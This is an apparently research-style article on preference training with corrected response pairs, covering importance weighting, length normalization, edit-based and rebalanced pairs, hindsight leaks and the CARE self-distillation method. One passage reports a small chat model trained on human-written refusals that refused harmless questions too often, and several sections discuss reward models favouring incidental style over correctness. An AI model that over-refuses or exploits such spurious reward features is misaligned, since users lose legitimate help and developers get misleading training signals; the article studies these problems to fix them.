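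w = [ π_now(y⁺ | x) · π_now(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π_old(y⁺ | x) · π_old(y⁻ | x) ]

Multiplying by π_now alone is a proper correction only if π_old gave every response the same probability. The denominator, π_old, is then constant and does not affect the pairs' relative weights.

In the delivery service example, the old model opened 80% of its replies with an apology and 20% with the order's status. If the current model behaves the same way, the log needs no correction. Weighting each reply by the current probability of its opening would still change the 80–20 split to 94–6, because it counts each opening's frequency twice. The thought experiment behind Weighted Preference Optimization avoids this double counting if each response appears once in the dataset. But the dataset can contain 800 differently worded apologies as separate entries, which together still over-represent apologies.

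Ackermann and colleagues use the full ratio to retrain a reward model. They first fit a reward model to pairs sampled from the original language model. After some reinforcement learning, they fit a new reward model to the same pairs, now weighted toward the current language model, and continue training the language model against it. This requires no new responses or labels. The benefit depends on the reward model being too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. It then has to fit some comparisons better than others, and the weights make it fit more closely those the current language model is likely to produce.

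The experiments used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled about 278,000 pairs per task and later compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers. The table shows win rates for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The result in the last row used three rounds of reward-model training.

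| Method | Pythia, summaries | Qwen, summaries | Pythia, chat | Qwen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| Weighted Preference Optimization | 47.0% | 77.1% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Weighted Preference Optimization did worse than DPO in both chat comparisons and slightly worse in a summarization test with a larger Pythia model, although Ackermann and colleagues write that it consistently improved on DPO.

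The importance weights probably explain only part of the gain from retraining. Each round also changed the penalty for moving away from a reference model, using the latest model as the reference instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing the reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the complete three-round method reached 71.7%.

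The weights were also very weak. To control their variance, the researchers raised them to the power η = 0.001 and replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which limits the ratio to 10. With both changes, no pair could count more than about 1.002 times as much as in unweighted training. They suggest that this η roughly matches a geometric mean over tokens, but that would require a power of about 0.009 for their 106-token chat responses. Stronger weights did not clearly improve results, as values of η from 0.001 to 0.03 produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no consistent trend.

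The method assumes that the original model wrote both responses and that its probabilities are known. It also assumes that the same two texts would get the same judgement whichever policy produced them, so the label's probability cancels in the derivation. Corrected pairs violate both assumptions. A proper weight would divide the current model's probability of writing the correction by the corrector's probability of writing it, h.

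### Importance weights inside DPO

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio directly to the DPO loss, with the reference model as π_old. The goal is to prevent over-optimization, in which a model keeps moving away from the reference model while its answers get worse.

While the model is close to its starting point, a squared term in the DPO loss acts like the Kullback–Leibler penalty if the current model writes the responses. On stored responses, the term stops matching the penalty as the model changes, and training can shift probability to text that nobody rated. Nguyen and colleagues prove that reweighting the pairs restores the match if the reference model wrote both responses and the current and reference models can produce the same texts.

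The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. With β = 0.01 on Reddit summaries, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, whereas the weighted version improved or stayed level. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's answers. When both methods trained on UltraFeedback, the difference in AlpacaEval 2 win rate was small, at 6.3% for the weighted version and 5.8% for DPO. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, so dividing by the reference model's probability did not give true importance weights there. The preference labels came from a judge comparing the responses, so this is another test on data with mixed authors where authorship did not determine the labels.

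For a corrected pair, this weight starts at exactly 1 because the current and reference models are identical, so a strange correction gets full influence at first. If training raised the correction's log-probability by 40 and left the logged response's unchanged, the weight would reach e^40 if it were not capped. If both log-probabilities fall, to −160 and −110 as in the displacement example, the weight drops to e^(−60) and training on the pair stops. The method can therefore limit likelihood displacement, but the model still learns the corrector's style.

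The next table shows the same pair after a smaller change, with log-probabilities of −140 for the correction and −80 for the logged response. It also uses an assumed log-probability of −100 for the corrector writing the correction.

| Weight | Log of the full weight | Weight used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Preference Optimization, length-normalized | −220 | 0.11 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | −10 | 0.00005 |
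| Reward-model retraining, original model in both denominators | −10 | 0.99 |
| Reward-model retraining, corrector's probability for the correction | −60 | 0.94 |

The current model would rarely write either response, so a proper weight would be e^(−60). The flattened version gives the pair almost full weight and therefore keeps any of the corrector's habits it contains in training.

### Doubly robust preference training

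Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt doubly robust estimation to preferences. They estimate how often a response from policy π would be preferred to one from the reference policy, and then train π to raise that figure. For a logged pair y₁ and y₂, the estimate averages

½ · Σ_a E_{y~π}[ ĝ(x, y, y_a) ] + ½ · [ w(y₁) − w(y₂) ] · [ Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂) ]

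Here ĝ predicts the chance that the first response it is given is preferred, Z is 1 if people preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and w is π divided by the estimated reference policy. The first part uses the prediction, and the second uses the logged preferences to correct the prediction's errors.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated film reviews for which they knew the true value, 0.681. The estimator still worked with random numbers in place of ĝ, or with the wrong reference policy. With both faults, its error hardly fell after 800 pairs. On Reddit summaries, their training method beat DPO, PPO and seven variants of DPO, winning between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with the variants. On dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry model for ĝ only matched DPO.

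The guarantee assumes that one reference policy produced both responses independently. Xu and colleagues recognize that several models may have written the data, and suggest fine-tuning a model on all the responses to estimate the reference policy. With corrected pairs, this would give an equal mixture of the corrector and the logging policy. But the two responses in a pair are not independent draws from that mixture, because every pair contains exactly one response from each source.

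When the importance-weighted estimate is used alone with this mixture, its expected value is the average of h/(h + μ) over the new policy's responses. This ratio is the probability that the corrector wrote a response, given that it came from one of the two sources. In the earlier closing-offer example, the ratio is 0.82 for a wrong answer with the offer and 0.14 for a right answer without it. A preference model trained on the same pairs adds a second estimate of who wrote the response.

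Poor overlap can also make the correction term in a doubly robust estimate negligible. In a simulated example from *OTROPE* (2026), this happened because the importance weights were close to zero with high probability. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the prediction model, including any bias it has.

### The bias from clipping and length normalization

Length normalization has become common in reinforcement learning too. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) takes the T-th root of the importance weight of a T-token response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that taking the root reduces variance but makes the correction for the change in policy inexact.

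*VESPO* (2026) derives the distribution that such weights produce. For responses of length T, it is proportional to

μ(y)^(1 − 1/T) · π(y)^(1/T)

where μ is the logging policy. At 100 tokens, the exponents are 0.99 for the logging policy and 0.01 for the current one. The longer the response, the less the weights correct. If the current model makes each token 10% more likely on average, a 20-token response should have a weight of about 7 and a 200-token response a weight of about 190 million. After normalization, both weights are 1.1. *VESPO* and *ReSPO* (2026) instead apply one fixed curve to the full weight at every length. That still introduces bias, but the strength of the correction no longer depends directly on length.

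With length normalization, reweighting adjusts only slightly for the fact that the model would be unlikely to write the corrections. The remaining bias is the reason the model can still learn from corrected pairs.

A cap limits large weights but leaves weights near zero unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues got their best summary results with a cap of about 2.7. Their printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the limit, which would set a floor instead of the cap they describe. A developer who copied it literally would keep training on every pair whose weight should have fallen close to zero, and would lose the early-stopping effect.

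Reinforcement learning often uses a third device, which removes a response's gradient once its ratio moves too far from 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the permitted range must match the type of ratio. Full ratios for long responses almost always fall outside the usual range of 1 ± 0.2, so nearly all the gradient disappears. Length-normalized ratios almost never leave that range, so the limit has almost no effect. GSPO's published range for these ratios is roughly a thousand times narrower. In the worked example, the correction's normalized ratio is e^0.1, or 1.11, which is within the usual range but far outside GSPO's.

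### A direct test on speech

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained speech models on pairs with the same structure as corrected pairs. The preferred side was always an expert's speech and the rejected side was always the student model's own. The experts were human recordings and a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS. The table gives word error rates on one test set, where lower is better:

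| Student and expert | Before training | DPO | Weighted Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.81% |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.22% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 13.03% |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.59% |

The source of the preferred speech mattered more than the weighting. Both methods improved the students when the preferred speech came from Qwen3-TTS and made them worse when it came from human recordings. This may be partly because the recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when Vu and colleagues converted them into CosyVoice's speech tokens. With human recordings, weighting limited the damage for GPT-SoVITS but not for CosyVoice. On a second test set, weighting beat DPO in only one of the four cases, again GPT-SoVITS with human recordings. These are single results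 without significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Weighting also did not prevent the failure that comes with a small β. When Vu and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.01, the value Zhou and colleagues had used for text, CosyVoice's error rate with human recordings rose to 29.8% under DPO and 25.6% under the weighted version. Two losses that score the preferred and rejected responses separately, without importance weights, kept the error rate below 3.8% at both values of β.

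## Changing the pairs so that authorship no longer predicts the label

Weighting doesn't change the labels, so the corrector's text is still preferred in every pair. A developer who can edit the texts or collect new labels has better options. The simplest is to keep each correction close to the logged response, which leaves fewer incidental differences for the model to learn from.

### Small edits in place of fresh answers

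D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the edits described in the first section, in which GPT-4 Turbo revised answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who makes a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. They compared the resulting dataset with three others built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Filtering left 29,000 to 32,000 pairs in each.

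| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | GPT-4 Turbo's edit of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Fresh answers | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| Judged pairs | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judged, other models | Better of two answers from other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |

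Jaccard similarity is the share of the tokens in either response that appear in both, and the edit distance counts characters. An edited answer was only slightly closer to its draft than one Llama sample was to another, so the edits were not very small. In the answer about restaurants, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a number, but it also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and deleted Llama's closing question. A model trained on that pair can learn from all three changes.

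The same paper introduced Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), because DPO controls only the gap between the two implicit rewards. Writing r for the implicit reward, the version for preferred responses that are better than the model's own is

L_zero = σ( r(y⁻) ) − σ( r(y⁺) )

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 only if the preferred response becomes much more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one much less likely. In the worked example from the section on training dynamics, DPO's loss was 0.018 both when the correction gained 40 nats and when the correction lost 10 and the logged response lost 50. APO-zero's loss is −0.48 in the first case and −0.26 in the second, so minimising it favours the outcome in which the correction gained.

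The other version is for a model that is already better than its preferred responses:

L_down = σ( r(y⁺) ) − σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

It lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more. It might suit old corrections that the current model can improve on.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on every dataset with each of five objectives, making 18 passes through the data. After each pass they tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.5 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August version. The table gives the average change in points over the 18 tests, with the June version first. KTO-pair is an objective related to DPO that compares each implicit reward with the model's overall drift from the reference model.

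| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | Supervised | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | −1.7 / 2.8 | 0.8 / 2.9 | −0.9 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Fresh answers | −6.9 / −4.4 | −5.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.7 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / 0.2 |
| Judged pairs | 0.6 / 2.7 | −0.5 / 1.1 | −0.9 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Judged, other models | −0.7 / 2.9 | −2.9 / 1.2 | −1.6 / 0.4 | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 3.5 |

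GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response in the first two rows, so authorship predicts the label perfectly in both. DPO still scored five to seven points higher with revisions than with fresh answers, which is good evidence that working from the draft removes much of the harm. Under DPO, revisions were two points behind judged pairs in June and level with them in August. With the best objective for each dataset, revisions led judged pairs by 1.3 points on both versions, about as much as scores varied from one pass to the next.

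The paper's headline result is a larger gain of 7.65 points in June, from the best single checkpoint trained on revisions, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. But that checkpoint was chosen from 18 by its test score, which inflates the result for any method. More than half of the gain came from trivia questions, and accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, training on judged pairs produced a larger gain than training on revisions (7.6 points against 5.1).

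The trained model also picked up the reviser's style. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much, but training on the rest still made Llama's answers 520 characters longer with APO-zero and 966 longer with DPO. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when language models paraphrase a text, its style changes far more than its content and moves toward the paraphrasing model's own. A light edit changes fewer words, but the editor still chooses all the new ones. If GPT-4 Turbo adds a closing offer of help to one draft in ten and never removes one, the offer is rare in the data, but whenever only one response in a pair contains it, that response is the preferred one. Very light edits can also make both responses lose probability, as explained in the section on training dynamics.

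GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 are now old, and later methods have moved away from revising only the preferred response. Some have the model being trained write most of the preferred text, and others use edits to produce both rejected and preferred responses.

### Letting the model write the preferred response

As described in the first section, refusals written by people made Bilibili's small chat model refuse too often, while refusals that the model wrote itself under a special system prompt did not. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The person who wrote the human refusal apologizes, says they cannot answer for now and invites another question. The model, in its own refusal, says that it cannot give steps for creating computer viruses. The human version would fit any prompt, so training may have raised its probability after harmless questions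 too. Li and colleagues attribute the excess refusals to the low probability of the human-written text under the model, which is compatible with this explanation. They give no figures for the outcome, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The author ratio shows what the model's own refusals teach. Let s be the system prompt, which the developer removes before training. The best-fitting reward is then

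r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x, s) / π(y | x) ] + C(x)

By Bayes' rule, this measures how strongly the response suggests that the model had been told to refuse. The model's usual greetings, formatting and length appear on both sides and cancel, unless the instruction changes them. If the system prompt also includes an instruction to be brief, the model will learn to be brief.

An instruction cannot give a model an ability it lacks. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, write the first two to eight tokens of an answer and let the model in training finish it. They drew five answers to each prompt this way, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. "Typicality" is the length-normalized weight from Weighted Preference Optimization, which is close to 1 for text the model would normally write.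 Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Who wrote the five answers | Typicality | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen began, Gemma finished | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers | 0.68 | 0.151 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

A few borrowed tokens raised the reward most of the way to Qwen's level and barely reduced typicality. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also scored about 2.5 points higher on each benchmark than when it was trained on its own answers. Longer openings helped less, and the average reward began to fall once they passed 50 tokens.

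Even a short opening gives some evidence of which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize which of several models had written a text, and the classifiers were right about half the time from the first token alone. This does little harm in InCo-DPO, because both sides of a pair begin with Qwen's tokens. The reward model is a bigger concern. One prompt called for a specific event, and the model declined to give one in its own answer. When the answer began with "A few years ago", the model described an event in detail and the answer received a higher reward, though the model may well have made the event up.

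None of these datasets contained corrected pairs, since a reward model chose both sides from the same kind of text. A developer could adapt the method by using the start of a correction as the opening. In the delivery example, each reply would begin with the reviewer's statement that no courier has collected the order. The model would finish the reply several times, and a judge would choose between the results. Both sides would then contain the repair, so the pair would no longer directly train the model to make it. For that, the judge would also have to compare these replies with ones the model wrote unaided.

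### Pairs that the corrector loses

If a developer still wants the corrector's full text as the preferred response, the corrector's text also has to lose in some pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows why in a simplified setting. A DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. A correction in a corrected pair wins every time, and the model's prediction never reaches 100%, so DPO keeps making the correction more likely.

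In the marker example, 90% of corrections and 60% of logged responses are right, and the closing offer appears in 90% of corrections and 5% of logged responses. Suppose a judge who does not know who wrote each answer compares 10,000 such pairs. The judge picks the right answer 90% of the time when only one is right, and guesses when both or neither are. Corrections win 6,200 pairs and logged responses win 3,800. The best-fitting reward multiplies the odds of winning by 9 for a right answer and by 1 for the offer, compared with 6 and 171 under the original labels.

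Answers that contain the offer still win more often, because most of them are corrections and corrections are more often right. But in the 58% of pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, the offer makes no difference to which one wins. These pairs are the clearest evidence here that the offer does not matter, though developers often discard such near-ties as uninformative.

Different added pairs affect the two weights in different ways:

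| Added pair | Weight on the offer | Weight on being right |
|---|---|---|
| Right without offer beats wrong with offer | Falls | Rises |
| Right with offer ties with right without offer | Moves toward zero | No direct effect |
| Right with offer beats wrong with offer | No direct effect | Rises |
| Right with offer beats wrong without offer | Rises | Rises |

Comparing two drafts by the same corrector usually produces pairs like those in the third row. These pairs teach the model about accuracy, but adding more of them will not remove a preference for the offer. Pairs in which the offer ties or loses can remove it, even if every correction contains the offer and no logged response does. Importance weighting fails completely in that case.

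The new labels should replace the old ones. If the developer keeps the 10,000 original pairs and adds 10,000 judged copies, a right answer without the offer beats a wrong answer with it in only 47% of the combined comparisons. The judge's labels also have to be unaffected by the corrector's style, which is doubtful when the judge and the corrector are the same model.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that produces losing edits without asking a judge to compare authors. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy. It then improves a rejected answer on one of these qualities, and Crome labels the improved version as better than the original. The model also damages a preferred answer on one quality, and Crome labels the damaged version as worse. If the model adds a closing offer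 to everything it rewrites, the answer with the offer wins in the improved pairs and loses in the damaged ones. With equal numbers of both, the offer doesn't predict the label, but with three improved answers for every damaged one, the answer with the offer would win three times out of four. Removing the bias this way also depends on the model making the same incidental changes in both directions, and an answer made worse on purpose may be shorter or vaguer in ways that an improved one is not.

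Crome adds ties as well. One type takes the rejected answer, rewrites its content to match the preferred answer, keeps its original style and labels the two as equal. In the delivery example, the model's reply would keep its greeting and phrasing but state the reviewer's fact, and it would tie with the reviewer's version. The loss on a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the gap between the two rewards. It is lowest when the gap is zero. The paper's printed formula subtracts this term from the total loss, which would reward large gaps, so anyone implementing it should add the term instead.

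A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two responses directly scored 81.2% on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, after ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. Every version with ties was more robust than one with edits alone. Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback's judged data, so the gains on corrected pairs could be larger or smaller.

### One writer for both sides

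Another approach is to leave the labels alone and have a single model restate both responses in the same style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why rewriting only one side is not enough. To test whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change only that feature. GPT-4o also fixed spelling mistakes without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, which would suggest that the first letter changed the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both have the spelling fixed.

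A corrected pair made by editing compares an original with a rewrite, so it has the same fault. Sending both sides through the same rewriter would cancel the changes it makes to every text. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if those changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and have an additive effect on the reward.

Restating an answer does not hide its original author well. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five chat models had written an answer 97% of the time. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased all the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was still right 91% of the time. Accuracy on one-paragraph summaries was 58%, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test on four smaller models, accuracy also stayed above 90% when the models were given instructions about length and format, which fits the failure of such controls in *More is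 Less*. Some of the remaining differences are in content, such as how much detail a model gives, and a developer may want to keep some of them.

The model in training can do the rewriting itself, but in the InCo-DPO table, DPO on Gemma's rewrites of Qwen's answers did no better than DPO on Gemma's own answers. The rewrites had a typicality of only 0.68. Wang and colleagues add that an instruction that worked for Gemma could make Llama's rewrites score lower than answers Llama wrote from scratch.

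### Rebalancing habits across prompts

Developers can also create pairs in which the corrector's response is rejected, without writing or judging anything new, by reusing responses under the wrong prompts. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *RRM*. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts it, as a way to weaken the influence of spurious qualities, with Crome, which strengthens the influence of the intended ones.

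For each prompt, they take the preferred and rejected responses from two other prompts chosen at random. This gives 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses beats an off-topic one. A logged answer about a late delivery beats a polished correction about a refund.
- In six pairs, both responses are off-topic and they tie.

The corrector's habits now appear on winning, losing and tied responses. If the reward model learns to recognize off-topic answers perfectly, adding all 14 pairs for each original one in the marker example cuts the factor for the offer from 171 to about 1.4, but the factor for a right answer only from 6 to about 5. Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs remove the influence of such habits entirely, but a little remains in this example because the original pairs are still in the data.

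In theory the ties produce all of this effect, since topic alone can explain why an off-topic answer lost. But in the experiments, leaving out the ties changed little. The pairs with off-topic losers may have helped by slowing the reward model's early learning of style, because each stylistic habit appears equally often in their winning and losing answers.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. It raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. They then used the ordinary and rebalanced reward models to choose between a Gemma model's own answers, and trained Gemma on those choices with DPO. Gemma's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5% with the rebalanced reward model, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary one, and its answers were 29% shorter.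 In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to select answers that began with this phrase, and the rebalanced one did so much less.

This two-stage design suits corrected pairs because the language model trains only on its own text. However, it can miss a habit that the reward model favours only under some prompts. For example, a reward model can give an apology no credit under an unrelated question about cooking and still favour it whenever a customer complains. Rebalancing also cannot separate the effect of an apology from that of a repair if both appear in every correction. Liu and colleagues prove that when a habit and real quality are perfectly correlated in the original pairs, it is impossible to determine from those pairs which one people preferred.

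### Checking the result

A developer can check any of these remedies before relying on it, first by training a classifier to predict who wrote each response. The classifier should be strong and tested on prompts it did not see in training. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey, describes a detector of machine-written text whose success rate dropped from 70.3% to 4.6% after paraphrasing, while Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers were barely affected. A developer who used a weak detector would wrongly conclude that restating had removed the signs of authorship.

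High accuracy is not itself a failure, because the judge's labels in the marker example make the reward right without making the two authors any harder to recognize. The developer should take pairs that independent reviewers consider equally good and check that the response with the higher corrector score wins about half the time. For comparison, Sun and colleagues' classifiers were only 50% to 60% accurate at distinguishing answers that one model had written under different sampling settings, where guessing gives 50%.

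The next test holds content fixed and varies style. A language model rewrites each response in the corrector's style and then back again, and the developer compares the rewards of the two rewrites, as in RATE. A second set of rewrites holds style fixed and changes whether the answer is right. In the marker example, the reward trained on the original labels would rise by 5.1 for the offer and only 1.8 for a right answer, showing that it favors the offer over correctness. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on two rewrites each of 25,000 film reviews. They also found that, for several public reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones greatly overstated the effect of length.

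The last test uses judged pairs, in which authorship does not predict the label. The result depends heavily on which model the answers are sampled from. Suppose the developer draws one right and one wrong answer from the old logging policy. Only 5% of that policy's answers contain the offer, so the faulty reward still prefers the right answer 95% of the time, matching its score on the corrected pairs. If the samples come from a model that makes the offer in half of its answers, the figure falls to 75%. Training on the faulty reward eventually puts the offer in nearly every answer, and the reward then scores well on the test again. The developer should therefore sample from checkpoints throughout training, or select test pairs in which the suspected habit appears in the wrong answer as often as in the right one.

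## Hindsight knowledge in corrections, and training with corrections as hints

A correction can be true and well written but still harmful to train on, because the corrector often knows more than the model did. Suppose the reviewer of the late-delivery chat reads it the next morning with the full order record, which shows that the food was ready and waiting for a courier. The reviewer writes a correction saying that the order is ready. But the model had only the tool's "not picked up", which fits an unfinished meal as well as a finished one. The correction contains a *hindsight leak*, meaning content that the model could not have known when it answered.

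### How true corrections can teach false claims

Suppose the food is still cooking in 70% of orders marked "not picked up", and the model always guesses that it is still cooking. The guess is right 70% of the time. If reviewers correct only the replies that turned out to be false, every correction will correctly say that the food is ready. A model that learns to say the food is ready whenever the tool returns "not picked up" will be right only 30% of the time.

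Correcting a random sample of replies would not solve the problem. Reviewers with the order records would write "still cooking" for 70% of the orders and "ready" for 30%. A model that imitated them perfectly would make each claim at the same rate, but without the records it could not match the claims to the right orders. It would be right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, which is still worse than its original guess. It would always be right to say that no courier has collected the order yet, but reviewers who know more have little reason to write that.

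In the notation of the earlier sections, let z be what the corrector found out later. The corrector's probability of writing y, as it appears in the data, is then an average over everything z might have been:

h(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · h(y | x, z)

The pairs contain x and y but not z, so the author ratio uses this average. Training handles the effects of the reviewer's knowledge in the same way as the reviewer's phrasing habits.

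Better labels do not remove a hindsight leak, in which a correction uses facts the model did not have. A judge with access to the order record would also prefer the specific answer, and a model that rewrites both replies in one style would keep the unsupported claim. To catch the leak, the judge would need to be given only the model's input and to count an unsupported claim as an error even when it is true. If the model could have looked up the missing fact, the best correction is the tool call that does so.

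### How CARE builds a repair

Jiang and colleagues designed CARE's repairs to exclude such leaks. CARE retrains Keeta's in-house customer-service model, which has 31 billion parameters and handles after-sales chats in seven regions. An external frontier model inspects those chats for failures, without access to quality scores or to the name of the model that wrote the replies. A separate review must then confirm each failure.

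One chat from Saudi Arabia shows why the inspector has to consider what the model knew. A customer complained that the refund for a cancelled order had not arrived after more than an hour. The model never gave the refund's status, and the system displayed a card for an order from a different restaurant. The inspector still judged the replies correct because the tool had returned no order number. In that case, the company's written procedure allows only one reply, asking the customer to choose the order from a list. A more satisfying answer would have required the order record, which the model did not have.

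A tool or the procedure may also have caused a confirmed failure. In another chat, the model reported on a three-day-old order after the customer had named a different restaurant, but the tool had returned that old order too. If something other than the model caused the first error, engineers fix it and take no training data from the chat, even if the model made mistakes later.

For the model's own failures, CARE finds the first decision the model got wrong and cuts the conversation there. Training uses the exact input the model had at that moment, including the earlier messages, the tool definitions and the text of the procedure. This input excludes the faulty reply, the remaining messages, the outcome and the inspector's diagnosis, which are all hindsight. Later turns would make poor examples anyway, because they follow from a mistake that a corrected model would not have made.

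GPT-5.6-Sol then proposes a repair of that one reply. In symbols, it looks for

y⁺ = the y in A(x) ∩ M(x) with the smallest δ(y, y⁻)

where A(x) is the set of replies that the procedure accepts, M(x) is the set of replies whose factual claims the input supports, and δ measures how much the repair changes. GPT-5.6-Sol has access to the diagnosis, so it knows what was wrong with the reply. But it may not use later facts to make the repair more specific than the input allows. In the delivery example, it may delete the claim about the kitchen, but it may not add a status that the system recorded afterwards.

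The repair must also follow the procedure that was in force at the time of the chat. Keeta revises its procedures often, and the prompt contains the version that applied to that chat. If the repair followed a later version, training would teach the model to ignore the rules in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues keep repairs from several versions of the procedures so that the model learns to follow whichever version is in its prompt. They have not yet tested whether this helps the model follow a revised procedure.

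Automatic checks confirm that only the one reply has changed and that any tool call in it is valid. An independent verifier then answers seven questions, such as whether the error was the model's fault and whether the repair corrects it, and rejects the repair if any answer is unsatisfactory. None of the questions is directly about whether the repair contains later facts, though those about eligibility for training and the limits of the change may cover this. The ban on hindsight seems to depend mainly on GPT-5.6-Sol following its instructions. Jiang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on repairs that contained later facts, so they did not measure how much harm the ban prevents.

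### Using the correction as a hint

CARE uses the repairs as hints rather than training the model to write them. This method is called *on-policy self-distillation*. Song and Zheng (2026) describe the general idea in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. One copy of a model receives extra information, such as a solution or feedback, and its predictions guide the training of another copy that does not have that information. The extra information is called *privileged* because the model will not normally have it when deployed.

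In CARE, each training step works as follows:

1. The model samples a new reply ŷ to the logged prompt x, without any hint.
2. A frozen copy of the model receives the same prompt plus a hint I, which contains the diagnosis, the procedure, the faulty reply and the repair.
3. The hinted copy reads the new reply one token at a time. At each position, it gives a probability for every token that could come next.
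4. Training moves the model's own probabilities toward those of the hinted copy.

Let p_t(v) be the model's probability for token v at position t, and q_t(v) the hinted copy's. Both depend on the tokens of ŷ written so far. The loss at that position is

ℓ_t = max( 0, Σ_v q_t(v) · log [ q_t(v) / p_t(v) ] )

where the sum covers the 32 tokens that the hinted copy considers most likely. Over the whole vocabulary, the sum would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence and could never be negative. A partial sum can be negative when the model already puts more probability on those 32 tokens than the hinted copy does, and the max stops training from concentrating the model further. The total loss averages ℓ_t over all the tokens that the model generated.

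Suppose the model has written "Your order" and gives an 80% probability to "is" (as in "is being prepared") and 20% to "has" (as in "has not been collected"). With the hint, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. The loss is then 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.15. The loss is zero at a position in the greeting where the two copies agree. Training therefore acts mostly on the decision that the hint affects, whereas DPO also acts on incidental differences in wording.

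This use of corrections also suits old logs. The model writes a new reply each time, so the logged response does not have to resemble its current output. If an updated model no longer makes the mistake, the two copies will often agree and the loss will be small, whereas DPO would still lower the probability of the old response.

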